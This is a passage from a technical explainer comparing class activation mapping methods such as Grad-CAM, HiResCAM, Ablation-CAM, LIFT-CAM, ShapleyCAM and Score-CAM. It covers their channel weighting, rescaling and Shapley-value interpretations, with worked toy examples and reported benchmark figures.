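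The four methods between 19.9 and 23.8 are too close to rank. If the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations, scores varied by 9 to 13 points from image to image. Opti-CAM finds its weights by optimisation, and the researchers had to adjust the optimisation settings for their network, so its score partly reflects their choices. Grad-CAM++ scored higher than Grad-CAM, as one would expect of a method that drops negative gradients and so has little to subtract from the map. But Score-CAM scored lowest of the methods that failed, even though its weights, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues define them, are never negative either.

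The measure is also lenient because it counts only pixels with no path to the output. The head ignores every grid value below the fifth row, including more than five grid rows between pixel rows 81 and 170, but a method can highlight those rows without penalty.

### Whether rescaling caused the error

Rescaling alone can give positive values to a part of the image that the network cannot see. Suppose a raw map has the values 6, 0 and −2, and the 0 is in the unseen part. Min-max rescaling without a ReLU adds 2 and divides by 8, which gives 1, 0.25 and 0. The raw map was correct, but the mask shows mild support where the network had no information. If the three values cover equal areas, this mask has a $\mu$ of about 0.24, slightly above Grad-CAM's score on STACK-MIX. With a ReLU first, the rescaled values are 1, 0 and 0, and $\mu$ is 0.

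The table is therefore evidence about channel weights only if negative values were removed before the maps were shifted. Taimeskhanov and colleagues state that Grad-CAM's scores are upsampled and normalised in practice, and that they used public implementations where possible, but they do not specify the rescaling for each method. Their formulas apply a ReLU to every method in the table except EigenCAM, for which they give no formula. A common Grad-CAM library, with a copy on Hugging Face, sets negative values to zero before it applies min-max rescaling and enlarges the result, so a value of 0 stays at 0. The researchers may not have used this library.

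HiResCAM's scores are better evidence of whether the code removed negative values before rescaling. Its raw maps are exactly 0 in the unseen zone, so min-max rescaling without a ReLU would have raised the whole zone above 0 in any map with a negative value elsewhere. The scores were 0.0 with no spread across the 200 maps, so either the code removed negative values or none of the maps had any, which is unlikely. If the other methods went through the same steps, their raw maps were already positive in the unseen zone.

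### Why one weight per channel fails

The earlier channel has the value 2 at both positions and true contributions of (6,0). A method with a single channel weight $w$ produces the map $(2w,2w)$. If the second position lies behind the wall, the method can darken it only by setting $w$ to 0, which also darkens the position the network can see.

A better estimate of the weight doesn't fix the error. Ablation-CAM removes the channel and records the relative fall in the score. Here the score falls from 6 to 0, so the weight is 1 and the map is (2,2). That weight is correct for the channel as a whole, which produced the entire score, but the method also applies it at a position where the channel had no effect. XGradCAM comes closer to a solution because it counts gradients more heavily where the channel is strongly active. A channel that is active only behind the wall then gets a weight of 0. But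 a channel that responds to both animals gets a positive weight from the upper one, so it highlights the lower one too.

In a real network, many channels overlap at each position and their errors can cancel. If channels with negative weights dominate at an unseen position, the sum is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, which appears black. An unseen object of a different class may stay dark for this reason, since it tends to activate channels with negative weights for the class being explained. This cancellation is less likely when the image shows two animals of the same class.

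HiResCAM multiplies each value by the gradient at its own position. The gradient is zero wherever the first dense layer has only zero weights, so the lowest 9 rows of the map are 0 whatever the later layers do. The values in the top 5 rows could still mislead, because the network has three dense layers and Draelos and Carin's proven guarantee does not cover it.

HiResCAM also makes the opposite error. After upsampling, its map is 0 from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, although only 24% is hidden from the network. An animal's legs at pixel row 120 could affect the class score through the receptive fields of the upper grid rows, but the mask would always show them as irrelevant. The zeros are correct on the 14×14 grid but become misleading when upsampling assigns each grid value to its own patch of the image.

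### A theorem about untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that a network with random weights can be expected to show the same fault. The theorem concerns a simpler network for greyscale images, with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and a single linear layer that computes the class score. The linear layer's weights are zero for the lower half of the pooled grid. All other weights, including the filters', are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. Grad-CAM uses the channels before pooling, when they have $h \times w$ positions; after pooling they have $h' \times w'$.

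The proof has four steps:

1. Max pooling passes each gradient back to one position in its block. Grad-CAM's weight for a channel is therefore the sum of that channel's weights in the linear layer, divided by $hw$. Half of these are zero and the rest are random, so the channel weight is a normal variable with mean 0.
2. The raw map at a position is the sum of the channels' values there, each multiplied by its random channel weight. If the filters are held fixed, this sum is also normal with mean 0. Its standard deviation $s$ depends on how active the channels are at that position. Whether the position is in the upper or lower half plays no part, because each channel weight applies everywhere.
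3. The ReLU replaces the negative outcomes with 0. The average of what remains is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$, which is positive if any channel is active.
4. The channels' activity depends on the patch of the image under the filters. With many filters, the sum of their squared responses is rarely far below its expected value. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, it reaches at least half of that value with a probability of at least $1 - 20/V$.

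Combining these steps gives a lower bound on the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at position $(i,j)$ when there are more than 20 filters:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(i,j)\big] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\; \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\; \lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image at that position. The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it is the same on both sides of the wall.

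The average is positive only because of the ReLU, without which the expected value would be 0 at every position. The theorem shows that, on average over random networks, Grad-CAM responds to activity in the image whether or not the head can use it. It does not imply that Grad-CAM will highlight the unseen zone in any particular network, because even with the ReLU, a given position is dark in about half of all random networks.

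Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau acknowledge in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (IJCAI 2025) that the main limitation of their analysis is that it covers only networks at initialisation. The proof relies on the head's weights being unrelated to what the channels detect, but training links the two. The full paper cites work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but the experiment with the masked VGG is much better evidence about trained networks.

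### Networks with global average pooling

The fault can occur only if the network's head treats positions differently. Global average pooling gives every position in a channel the same influence, so no weights after it could exclude the bottom rows. If a single linear layer follows the pooling, as in ResNet, weighting each channel by that layer's weight for the class gives an exact map of the class score. Score-CAM, Opti-CAM and EigenCAM choose their weights in other ways, so their maps can still be wrong on these networks, though for a different reason.

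Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the theorem's assumption of a single linear layer by pointing out that this design has dominated since ResNet. But ResNet pools before that layer, which rules out the half-masked weights that the theorem also assumes. They leave extending the theorem to ResNet-like networks for future work.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) did find the fault in a ResNet-152, but only after they changed its pooling. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2×2 grid and passed each through the convolutional layers separately. Each photograph had its own head, which averaged only over that photograph's positions, so the other three could not influence its class scores. The photographs at the top left and bottom right showed the same class.

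When used to explain the score for the top-left photograph, Grad-CAM also highlighted the one at the bottom right. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, which also use one weight per channel, highlighted both photographs too. LayerCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each position, did not. The other two photographs were just as disconnected, but Grad-CAM's maps concentrated on the matching pair. This fits the explanation that an unseen object stays dark only if it activates the wrong channels for the class. Rao and colleagues report similar trends across seven networks, including VGG-19 and GoogLeNet.

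Their result does not contradict the algebra for ordinary ResNets. A head that averages over one quarter of the grid gives every other position zero weight, which has the same effect as the wall in the masked VGG. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that typical networks do not have such heads. They also describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for a good method, because the test cannot show whether a map is correct within the photograph the head uses.

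Ordinary VGG networks fall between these cases. Their first dense layer has a separate weight for each position, but training doesn't normally set whole rows of weights to zero, so the scores in the table are a poor guide to the size of the error in these networks. Draelos and Carin's distance measurements on trained networks without pooling show that averaging the gradients causes errors even when no part of the image has been deliberately hidden from the network. Rao and colleagues note that failing their test could matter in practice where a model has learned to rely on a fixed region of the image. This could happen with a stationary camera, and a Grad-CAM map might then highlight a similar object in a part of the scene that the model ignores.

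## Channel weights as shares of the prediction in Ablation-CAM, LIFT-CAM and ShapleyCAM

To avoid gradient saturation, several methods estimate each channel's share of the class score by comparing the network's output with and without that channel.

### Removing one channel at a time

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, made this comparison directly. They set every value of one channel to zero, compute the class score again, and use the relative fall as the channel weight:

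$$w_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(-k)}}{S_c}$$

Here $S_c^{(-k)}$ is the score without channel $k$. The weighted sum and the ReLU are the same as in Grad-CAM. For the saturated head $1-\max(0,1-a)$ with $a=2$, removing the channel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the weight is 1, whereas Grad-CAM's weight was 0.

Ablation-CAM needs one forward pass per channel, or 2,048 for ResNet-50. Only the head has to run again each time, because the layers before the removed channel give the same output. Even so, *Cluster-CAM* (2023) describes such methods as much slower than gradient-based ones. A later variant, Ablation-CAM++, reduces the number of passes by removing channels in groups, according to Eshghi and colleagues.

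Dividing by $S_c$ makes each weight a fraction of the class score. Rescaling cancels the division if the score is positive, but a negative score reverses the sign of every weight. In the toy network with a second weight of −2, the class score is −1. Removing channel 1, which supports the class, lowers the score by 1 to −2. Dividing that fall by −1 gives channel 1 a weight of −1, and the same calculation gives channel 2 a weight of 2. The raw map is then [[−4,4],[4,0]], and after the ReLU the mask is bright only at the two positions that counted against the class. The class a network predicts usually has a positive score, so this mainly affects maps for unlikely classes. Dividing by the absolute value of the score would prevent the sign reversal.

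To test Ablation-CAM, Desai and Ramaswamy kept only the pixels with the highest map values and measured the average relative fall in class probability. With 30% of the pixels, VGG-16's probability fell by 38.85% for Ablation-CAM, 43.36% for Grad-CAM and 60.01% for Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ had outperformed Grad-CAM in the paper that introduced it. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute that result to its larger highlights, which give no advantage when every method keeps the same number of pixels. On AlexNet, all three methods did badly, with falls of 77.19%, 81.32% and 79.34% respectively.

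### Channels that can replace each other

Removing channels one at a time fails to show their importance when two of them carry the same evidence. Suppose the class score is $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of two channels with one position each, and both are 1. The sum is already above 1, so a small change in either value doesn't affect the score, and both gradients are 0. Removing either channel leaves the score at 1, so Ablation-CAM also gives both a weight of 0, even though removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

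The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players, deals with such cases by averaging over different starting points. Add the players one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the result changes when each one joins. A player's Shapley value is the average of its changes. For $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives the result for any subset, this is

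$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets without player $k$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $k$.

In the example, $a$ and $b$ can join in only two orders. Whichever joins first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each channel gets (1+0)/2 = 0.5, and the two values add up to the score of 1.

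Shapley values add up to the difference between the result with all players and the result with none, a property called efficiency. A player that never changes the result gets 0, interchangeable players get equal values, and the values for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the two games' values. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties.

A fair share still does not tell how much the score would fall without the channel. Three different heads give the same shares when $a=b=1$:

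| Class score | Gradient for each channel | Fall after removing one channel | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a \cdot b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Either channel is enough in the first row, and both are necessary in the last. The Shapley value divides the credit equally in both rows, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Removing a channel is a better way to test whether the network can work without it.

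### LIFT-CAM

In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) treated each channel as a player in a game whose result is the class score, and used the channel's Shapley value as its weight. An absent channel is set to 0 at every position. They call these weights SHAP values, after an existing framework that applies Shapley values to a model's inputs. By the efficiency property of Shapley values, the weights add up to the class score minus the score the head gives when all channels are zero.

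The last layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so evaluating all $2^{512}$ subsets is infeasible. Jung and Oh first estimated the values from randomly drawn channel orders, which takes about 512 passes per order. Their faster method, LIFT-CAM, uses DeepLIFT, an attribution technique that compares the network's activity with a reference, here the activity when all channels are zero. At each non-linear step, DeepLIFT replaces the local slope used in a gradient with the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. One backward pass then gives a contribution for every position in every channel, and LIFT-CAM sums these within each channel to get its weight.

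In the redundant example, the sum $a+b$ rises from 0 to 2 while the score rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's ratio is therefore 0.5, and each channel gets 0.5, which matches its Shapley value. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, either channel alone is still enough, so the Shapley values remain 0.5 each. DeepLIFT's ratio becomes 1/3, which gives contributions of 2/3 and 1/3. These still add up to the score of 1, but they differ from the Shapley values. Jung and Oh argue that such errors are small because only a few non-linear steps follow the last convolutional layer in VGG, and none in ResNet, where LIFT-CAM is exact.

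They tested this on VGG-16 by using cosine similarity to compare each method's weights with estimates from 10,000 random orders for 500 images per dataset. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. They also multiplied 1,000 images from each dataset by the masks and measured the average drop, which is the mean relative fall in class probability with any rises counted as 0. The last two rows of the table give the results for weights estimated directly from random orders.

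| Channel weights | Similarity to Shapley values (ImageNet) | Average drop, ImageNet (%) | PASCAL VOC (%) | COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 31.89 | 30.73 | 30.74 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 30.53 | 17.20 | 20.87 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 29.91 | 17.49 | 23.66 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 29.41 | 25.49 | 23.99 |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 29.15 | 17.15 | 18.65 |
| 1 random order | – | 28.16 | 22.93 | 23.98 |
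| 100 random orders | – | 27.48 | 16.71 | 18.27 |

More orders led to smaller drops on all three datasets, which Jung and Oh take as support for Shapley values. The other results fit this less well, so the average drop evidently depends on more than the accuracy of the shares. Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both almost matched LIFT-CAM on PASCAL VOC, although Score-CAM, which derives its weights from masked copies of the input image, had the least similar weights. On ImageNet, a single random order did better than LIFT-CAM, even though it gives a very noisy estimate.

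Jung and Oh acknowledge that the measure favours maps with large values, so they also ran two tests that use only the ranking of the pixels. In the first, they kept a growing fraction of the highest-ranked pixels and calculated the area under the class-probability curve, where higher is better. LIFT-CAM scored 0.4712, Ablation-CAM 0.4685 and Grad-CAM 0.4427. In the second, they removed the highest-ranked pixels, so lower is better, and the scores were 0.0866, 0.0873 and 0.0891 in the same order. LIFT-CAM's lead over Ablation-CAM on ImageNet is tiny in both tests. Its clearest advantage is that it needs one backward pass, while Ablation-CAM needs 512 forward passes.

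### Why a fair share can still produce a wrong map

A channel's share of the score already reflects how active the channel is. LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM then multiply this share by the channel's values, so the activity counts twice.

Suppose two channels have values (4,0) and (0,2) across two positions, and the head averages each channel and applies weights of 1 and 2. The averages are 2 and 1, so each channel contributes 2 to a class score of 4. Each position also contributes 2, because the first channel is active only at the first position and the second channel only at the second position. CAM's raw map is 1×(4,0) + 2×(0,2) = (4,4), which correctly shows the two positions as equal.

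The Shapley values are 2 and 2, so LIFT-CAM's map is 2×(4,0) + 2×(0,2) = (8,4). Neither its average of 6 nor its total of 12 equals the score of 4. Max rescaling gives (1, 0.5), so the second position looks half as important as the first. Min-max rescaling, which Jung and Oh apply after the ReLU, gives (1,0) and hides the second position, which holds half of the evidence. In a larger map with an empty position, the smallest value would be 0 and the second position would appear at half brightness. Ablation-CAM divides both weights by 4, but rescaling cancels the division, so its mask has the same error.

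Dividing each share by the sum of its channel's values would correct the total. The weights become 2/4 and 2/2, and the map is (2,2), which adds up to 4. The XGradCAM formula in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* includes a division of this kind. But the credit can still go to the wrong positions. The earlier channel has values (2,2) and true contributions of (6,0), but spreading its share of 6 in proportion to its values gives (3,3).

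LIFT-CAM could avoid this error, because DeepLIFT computes a contribution for every position before LIFT-CAM adds them up within each channel. Adding them across channels at each position instead would give (6,0) in this case. For a linear head, this would match HiResCAM's map.

The double counting can also lower the similarity score of a method whose weights are correct. In the example with equal positions, CAM's weights of 1 and 2 give an exact map, but their cosine similarity to the Shapley values of 2 and 2 is 0.95. Grad-CAM's score of 0.489 on VGG-16 is below 1 partly because of real errors, since VGG's head is not linear, but the score does not separate those errors from the effect of double counting.

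In practice the effect may be modest. With ResNet-50's linear head, Ablation-CAM's weights differ from Grad-CAM's only by each channel's average activity and a constant. Desai and Ramaswamy kept the top 20% of pixels in this network and found that class probability fell by an average of 31.01% for Ablation-CAM and 31.70% for Grad-CAM. They had expected similar results because ResNet-50 lacks VGG's stack of fully connected layers. The result slightly favours Ablation-CAM, even though Grad-CAM's raw map is the exact decomposition of the class score here. Tests on masked images do not directly measure how the network's class score was summed.

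### Positions as players

The problem of dividing a channel's share among its positions does not arise if the positions themselves are the players. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Shap-CAM*, took this approach. A player is one position in the grid, with the values of all channels there, and the result of the game is the class probability. The map consists of the positions' Shapley values, so the method needs no channel weights at all. (Jung and Oh also use the name SHAP-CAM, for their estimates with channels as players.)

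A 7×7 grid has 49 positions and more than 500 trillion subsets, so Zheng and colleagues draw $m$ random orders, add the positions in each order and average each position's changes, which takes about $49m$ evaluations. Within one order the changes always add up to the full difference, so even a rough estimate has the right total. A position that never affects the head's output gets exactly 0, so the method should pass the test with the hidden part of the image, at least on the coarse grid.

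A removed position has to be filled with some value, and the choice affects the map. Zheng and colleagues use the average value of the feature map. If this means each channel's own average, a network with global average pooling gives the same output when all positions are absent as when all are present, because the channel averages don't change. The Shapley values then add up to 0 whatever the class score is, so the map shows where the evidence is concentrated but not how much there is in total. For the class score of the original toy network, whose raw map was [[4,−1],[−1,0]] with an average of 0.5, the Shapley values would be [[0.875,−0.375],[−0.375,−0.125]]. The empty position at the bottom right appears as weak evidence against the class because it holds less support than the average position.

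Zheng and colleagues report that Shap-CAM outperformed earlier methods in recognition and localisation tests. Neither kind of test establishes whether the average is a suitable replacement for a missing position.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM as approximations

In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Huaiguang Cai (2025) also treats positions as players but replaces the sampling with a formula. An absent position has the value 0 in all channels. Let $X$ hold all channel values for the image, and let $X_S$ hold the values at the positions in $S$ and zeros elsewhere. The quantity to be explained, $U$, could be the class score. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates it as a linear function near the actual values:

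$$U(X_S) \approx U(X) + \nabla U \cdot (X_S - X)$$

Adding position $j$ to any subset then changes $U$ by $\nabla U \cdot X_j$, where $X_j$ holds only the values at that position. The change is the same in every order, so it is the position's Shapley value. It equals the sum of gradient times value over the channels, which is what HiResCAM computes. Grad-CAM averages the gradients first, so its values are generally not Shapley values. Cai defends the averaging by arguing that gradients can be noisy, while the channels preserve the layout of the image. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the layer just before global average pooling, which Cai calls the optimal case.

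ShapleyCAM adds the second-order term, which describes how the gradients themselves change. With $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), adding position $j$ to a subset $S$ changes this term by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} X_j^\top H X_j - X^\top H X_j + X_S^\top H X_j$$

Averaged over all orders, half of the other positions are already present when $j$ joins, so $X_S$ averages to $\tfrac{1}{2}(X - X_j)$. Most of the expression cancels, leaving

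$$\phi_j = \nabla U \cdot X_j - \tfrac{1}{2} X^\top H X_j$$

ShapleyCAM averages the corrected gradients over each channel, as Grad-CAM does with ordinary gradients. The variant ShapleyCAM-H keeps them separate, as HiResCAM does. ShapleyCAM requires only one more backward pass than Grad-CAM, because software can compute the product of $H$ and $X$ without building all of $H$. On ResNet-50, processing the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 40 minutes with ShapleyCAM, 30 minutes with Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours with Score-CAM.

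The three heads from the earlier table show what the correction does when $a$ and $b$ are values at two different positions. For $a \cdot b$, both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM assigns a total of 2 to a score of 1. The second-order term subtracts 0.5 from each position, which gives the exact Shapley values. For $\min(1, a+b)$, the gradients and second derivatives are all 0 near the actual values, so ShapleyCAM gives both positions 0. A Taylor expansion uses only the function's behavior near the current image, so it misses changes in slope further away. DeepLIFT and sampling can account for these changes because they also use the output when the players are absent.

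### ReST, a mixture of score and probability

A map for the class score can highlight evidence that also supports other classes, while the gradient of the class probability becomes very small when the network is confident. Cai's remedy is a function called ReST (Residual Softmax Target-Class), which adds the logarithm of the probability to the score:

$$U_{\text{ReST}} = S_c + \ln p_c$$

If $M_c$ is Grad-CAM's raw map for the score of class $c$, the raw map for ReST is

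$$M_c^{\text{ReST}} = M_c + \sum_{m \neq c} p_m (M_c - M_m)$$

The sum compares the class with the other classes, giving more weight to those with a higher probability. When $p_c$ is close to 1, the sum is close to zero and mainly $M_c$ remains. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. The map for the probability did not highlight the animal, but the maps for the class score and for ReST did. Rescaling could not correct the faint map, probably because standard 32-bit numbers cannot distinguish such a probability from 1, which leaves only rounding errors to stretch. In another photograph, of a cat and a dog, the class-score map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the ReST map did not.

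Cai compared the three functions using Grad-CAM on ResNet-18. The average drop was 30.20% for the class score, 32.55% for the probability and 18.71% for ReST. But ReST's masks were also much brighter, with a complexity (a measure based on the sum of the mask's values) of 38.68, compared with 27.58 and 28.87. Brighter masks hide less of the image, which tends to reduce the drop. ADCC, a combined measure, is higher when the drop is small, the complexity is low and the map is stable. It was highest for the class score, at 77.80, compared with 77.22 for ReST and 76.38 for the probability. The ReST figures here are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for ShapleyCAM. The paper's figures for Grad-CAM with ReST are an average drop of 18.73% and an ADCC of 77.10, which lead to the same conclusion.

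The formula suggests that ReST's gain comes mainly from images on which the network was unsure. When the network is very confident, ReST and the class score give almost the same raw map, so their masks should hardly differ.

### What the second-order term adds

Cai used ReST in the main comparison, which covered 12 networks and the full ImageNet validation set. At the layer before global average pooling, ShapleyCAM had an ADCC of 77.22 on ResNet-18 and 78.77 on ResNet-50, compared with 77.10 and 78.64 for Grad-CAM. The average drop on ResNet-50 was 13.85% for ShapleyCAM and 13.84% for Grad-CAM. Random channel weights between −1 and 1 had an ADCC of 48.77 on ResNet-50, so Grad-CAM had already achieved nearly all of ShapleyCAM's improvement over random weights.

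The structure of the networks explains why the gain is so small. Linear layers have zero second derivatives, and so do ReLUs except at the point where they switch on. In a head made only of these layers, $H$ is zero for the class score, so ShapleyCAM is the same as Grad-CAM. The whole correction in these ResNets therefore comes from the logarithm of the softmax in ReST.

For Swin Transformers, image classifiers that mostly use attention instead of convolution, Cai also computed maps at an earlier point in the last block, where attention and other curved functions follow. There the second-order term raised ADCC from 27–35 with Grad-CAM to 41–49 with ShapleyCAM. But random weights scored 47–49, and ShapleyCAM beat them on only one of the four networks, by 0.2 points. A head that curves enough for the correction to matter may also curve too much for a second-order approximation to be accurate.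 Cai likewise suspects that polynomials approximate attention poorly.

### Weights that don't depend on the class score

According to Eshghi and colleagues, EigenCAM uses principal components of the network's features instead of gradients or class scores, so it does not try to divide up the class score. The first principal component is the combination of channels that captures the most activity across grid positions, and its coefficients serve as the channel weights.

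In the toy network, channel 1 is [[4,0],[0,0]] and channel 2 is [[0,2],[2,0]]. The channels are never active at the same position, and the sums of their squared values are 16 and 8. If the channel averages aren't subtracted, the first principal component is therefore channel 1 alone, and the map is [[4,0],[0,0]]. It resembles the mask for the class only by coincidence. If the 2s in channel 2 become 3s, its sum of squares rises to 18 and the map switches to [[0,3],[3,0]], which highlights the two positions that lower the class score. The map doesn't depend on the head's weights, so it is the same for every class. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the software needs a rule for which end of the map is bright.

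An EigenCAM map shows which pattern dominates the layer's response to an image. In a photograph with one large object, that pattern often belongs to the object, so the map can localise it well. The map can also be useful for networks without classes, but it cannot explain why a classifier chose "boxer" over "tiger cat".

DiffCAM (2025) bases its weights on differences between groups of images, so its maps show which features in an image set one group apart from another. These may not be the features the classifier relies on. If water appears in every boat photograph and in none of the comparison images, the channels that respond to water differ strongly between the groups, even if the head gives those channels a weight of zero for "boat". In that case, CAM would not highlight the water.

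## Score-CAM, which rescales each channel and lays it over the input

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses each channel as a mask over the input image, whereas Ablation-CAM removes the channel inside the network. Score-CAM then runs the network on what remains visible and gives the channel a high weight if the class score is high. A mask needs values between 0 and 1, so Score-CAM has to rescale every channel before it can compute any weights. Rescaling therefore affects the channel weights as well as how the final map looks.

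Wang and colleagues had two objections to gradients: saturation and what they call false confidence. They illustrate false confidence with three channels whose Grad-CAM weights were 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When the network was given only the region that each channel highlighted, the region from the channel with the largest weight raised the class score least. This is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it seems. A gradient weight is a rate per unit of activity, so a channel's contribution also depends on how active it is. The score for a masked image depends on everything the network can detect in the region, not just on one channel. Ranking the channels by weight and by score increase could therefore give different orders even with a linear head, where Grad-CAM's weights are exact.

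### From channels to weights

The published algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the image $X$ through the network and record the channels $A_k$ of the chosen layer.
2. Upsample each channel to the size of the image.
3. Apply min-max rescaling to each upsampled channel, which gives a mask $H_k$.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel.
5. Run the network on the masked image and subtract the class score of a baseline image $X_b$, whose values are all 0:
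$$D_k = S_c(X \circ H_k) - S_c(X_b)$$
6. Turn these differences into weights with a softmax across the channels:
$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(D_k)}{\sum_j \exp(D_j)}$$
7. Add up the weighted channels and set negative values to zero:
$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

The last step uses the raw channels $A_k$. The rescaled versions serve only to find the weights.

The softmax makes every weight positive. Channels rarely contain negative values, so the ReLU usually has nothing to remove, and no channel can darken the map. Even a region that lowers the class score adds some brightness. Subtracting a baseline score doesn't change the weights, because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. For example, the weights are unaffected by whether the code subtracts the score of the unmasked image, as TorchCAM, a library of these methods, does, or subtracts nothing,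 as in *score cam*, the Score-CAM file in a copy of the library pytorch-grad-cam.

Score-CAM runs the whole network once per channel, whereas Ablation-CAM repeats only the head. But Score-CAM can credit redundant evidence, which Ablation-CAM misses. For example, if a photograph shows two dogs, each dog alone still produces a high score for "dog". Wang and colleagues show an example in which Grad-CAM highlighted one of several objects of the same class and Score-CAM highlighted them all. Score-CAM has more trouble when the network requires two parts together, because neither part scores well alone and both channels get low weights.

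### What rescaling removes from a channel

Suppose one channel has values from 0 to 0.01 and another has the same spatial pattern with values from 0 to 10. Min-max rescaling turns both into the same mask. The network then receives the same masked image twice, and both channels get the same weight, although the first is barely active.

Score-CAM uses the raw channels in the final sum, which limits the distortion from rescaling. The strong channel adds at most $10\alpha$ to the map, and the weak one at most $0.01\alpha$. This difference would disappear if the sum used the rescaled channels instead. Suppose two channels have values (10, 0) and (0, 0.01), each with weight 0.5. The raw channels add up to (5, 0.005), which max rescaling turns into (1, 0.001). The rescaled channels would add up to (0.5, 0.5), and the mask would be (1, 1).

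Using raw channels still doesn't capture how the head uses each channel, however, because Score-CAM's weight for a channel depends on the region where that channel is active. Suppose two channels both have the values (10,0), and a linear head gives them weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so CAM's raw map is (0,0). Score-CAM gives the channels identical masks and therefore identical weights of 0.5, so its map is (10,0), which becomes (1,0) after rescaling.

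This may also explain why Score-CAM had the lowest error of the methods that failed on the network that could not see the bottom of the image. When used as a mask, a channel active only on the lower, unseen animal hides the upper one, so the class score is low and the softmax gives the channel a very small weight. A channel that responds to both animals leaves the upper one visible, so it gets a high weight and brightens both in the saliency map.

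Min-max rescaling can't turn a constant channel into a mask, because it would divide zero by zero. This happens whenever a filter's pattern appears nowhere in the image and the channel is 0 at every position. The code in *score cam* divides without checking for constant channels. The mask becomes "not a number", as does the network's output for that masked image, and the softmax then spreads the error to the weights of all the other channels. One constant channel could therefore make the whole map invalid unless another part of the library catches the error. InterpretDL, another library, leaves constant channels unscaled. A channel of zeros then hides the image but does no harm, because it adds nothing to the sum. But a channel with the value 3 everywhere would triple the contrast of the image.

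A channel that is active everywhere causes a milder problem. If its values run from 5 to 6, min-max rescaling completely hides the place where the value is 5, even though the channel responds there almost as strongly as at its peak.

### What multiplying does to a pixel

Before passing an image to a network, Wang and colleagues scale each colour to the range from 0 to 1, subtract its mean over the training images (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue) and divide by its standard deviation. An input value of 0 therefore represents the mean colour, a brownish grey, rather than black.

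Let $x$ be a pixel's original value, $\mu$ the mean and $h$ the value of the mask. Multiplying the preprocessed pixel by $h$ and then undoing the preprocessing gives

$$\mu + h(x - \mu) = h\,x + (1-h)\,\mu$$

Multiplying the mean-subtracted input by the mask blends each pixel with the mean colour. With a mask of 0.5, a red value of 0.8 becomes 0.5×0.8 + 0.5×0.485 ≈ 0.64. Masking the raw pixel before subtracting the mean would give 0.40. The network's input is about 0.69 in the first case and about −0.37 in the second, so masking the raw pixel turns a brighter-than-average value into a darker-than-average one. TorchCAM and *score cam* both multiply the network's input, so they blend with the mean colour if the user has already subtracted the mean.

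Blending with the mean colour lowers contrast, but it changes some pixels more than others. A pixel that already has the mean colour stays the same under any mask. A black pixel under a mask of 0.5 lightens to a red value of 0.24. At this mask value, edges and shapes keep half their contrast and a classifier may still recognise them, so the mask need not remove half of the evidence.

Score-CAM probably favors channels that are active across most of the image. Their masks leave nearly everything visible, so the masked image can get a high class score even if the channel's pattern has nothing to do with the class. The mask from a channel that responds only to a dog's nose leaves a small patch on a grey background, an image unlike any the network saw in training. Its low score may reflect the unfamiliar image as much as the importance of the nose.

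### The dog and the cat

Wang and colleagues compared weights with and without a softmax on a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. For "boxer", which the network predicted, both versions highlighted the dog. For "tiger cat", weights taken from the class score highlighted both animals, while weights taken after a softmax highlighted only the cat. They adopted the softmax for this reason.

It is unclear which softmax made the difference. The algorithm applies one across channels, but the text contrasts "pre-softmax" with "post-softmax" outputs and discusses the predicted probability of the cat, which suggests a softmax across classes. Software also differs. TorchCAM and *score cam* follow the algorithm, while InterpretDL weights each channel by the class probability of the masked image.

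The two operations can lead to quite different weights. Suppose one channel covers the cat, another covers the dog, and the only classes are "tiger cat" and "boxer". With only the cat visible, the scores are 8 for "tiger cat" and 5 for "boxer". With only the dog visible, they are 6 and 14. The baseline image has a "tiger cat" score of 2.

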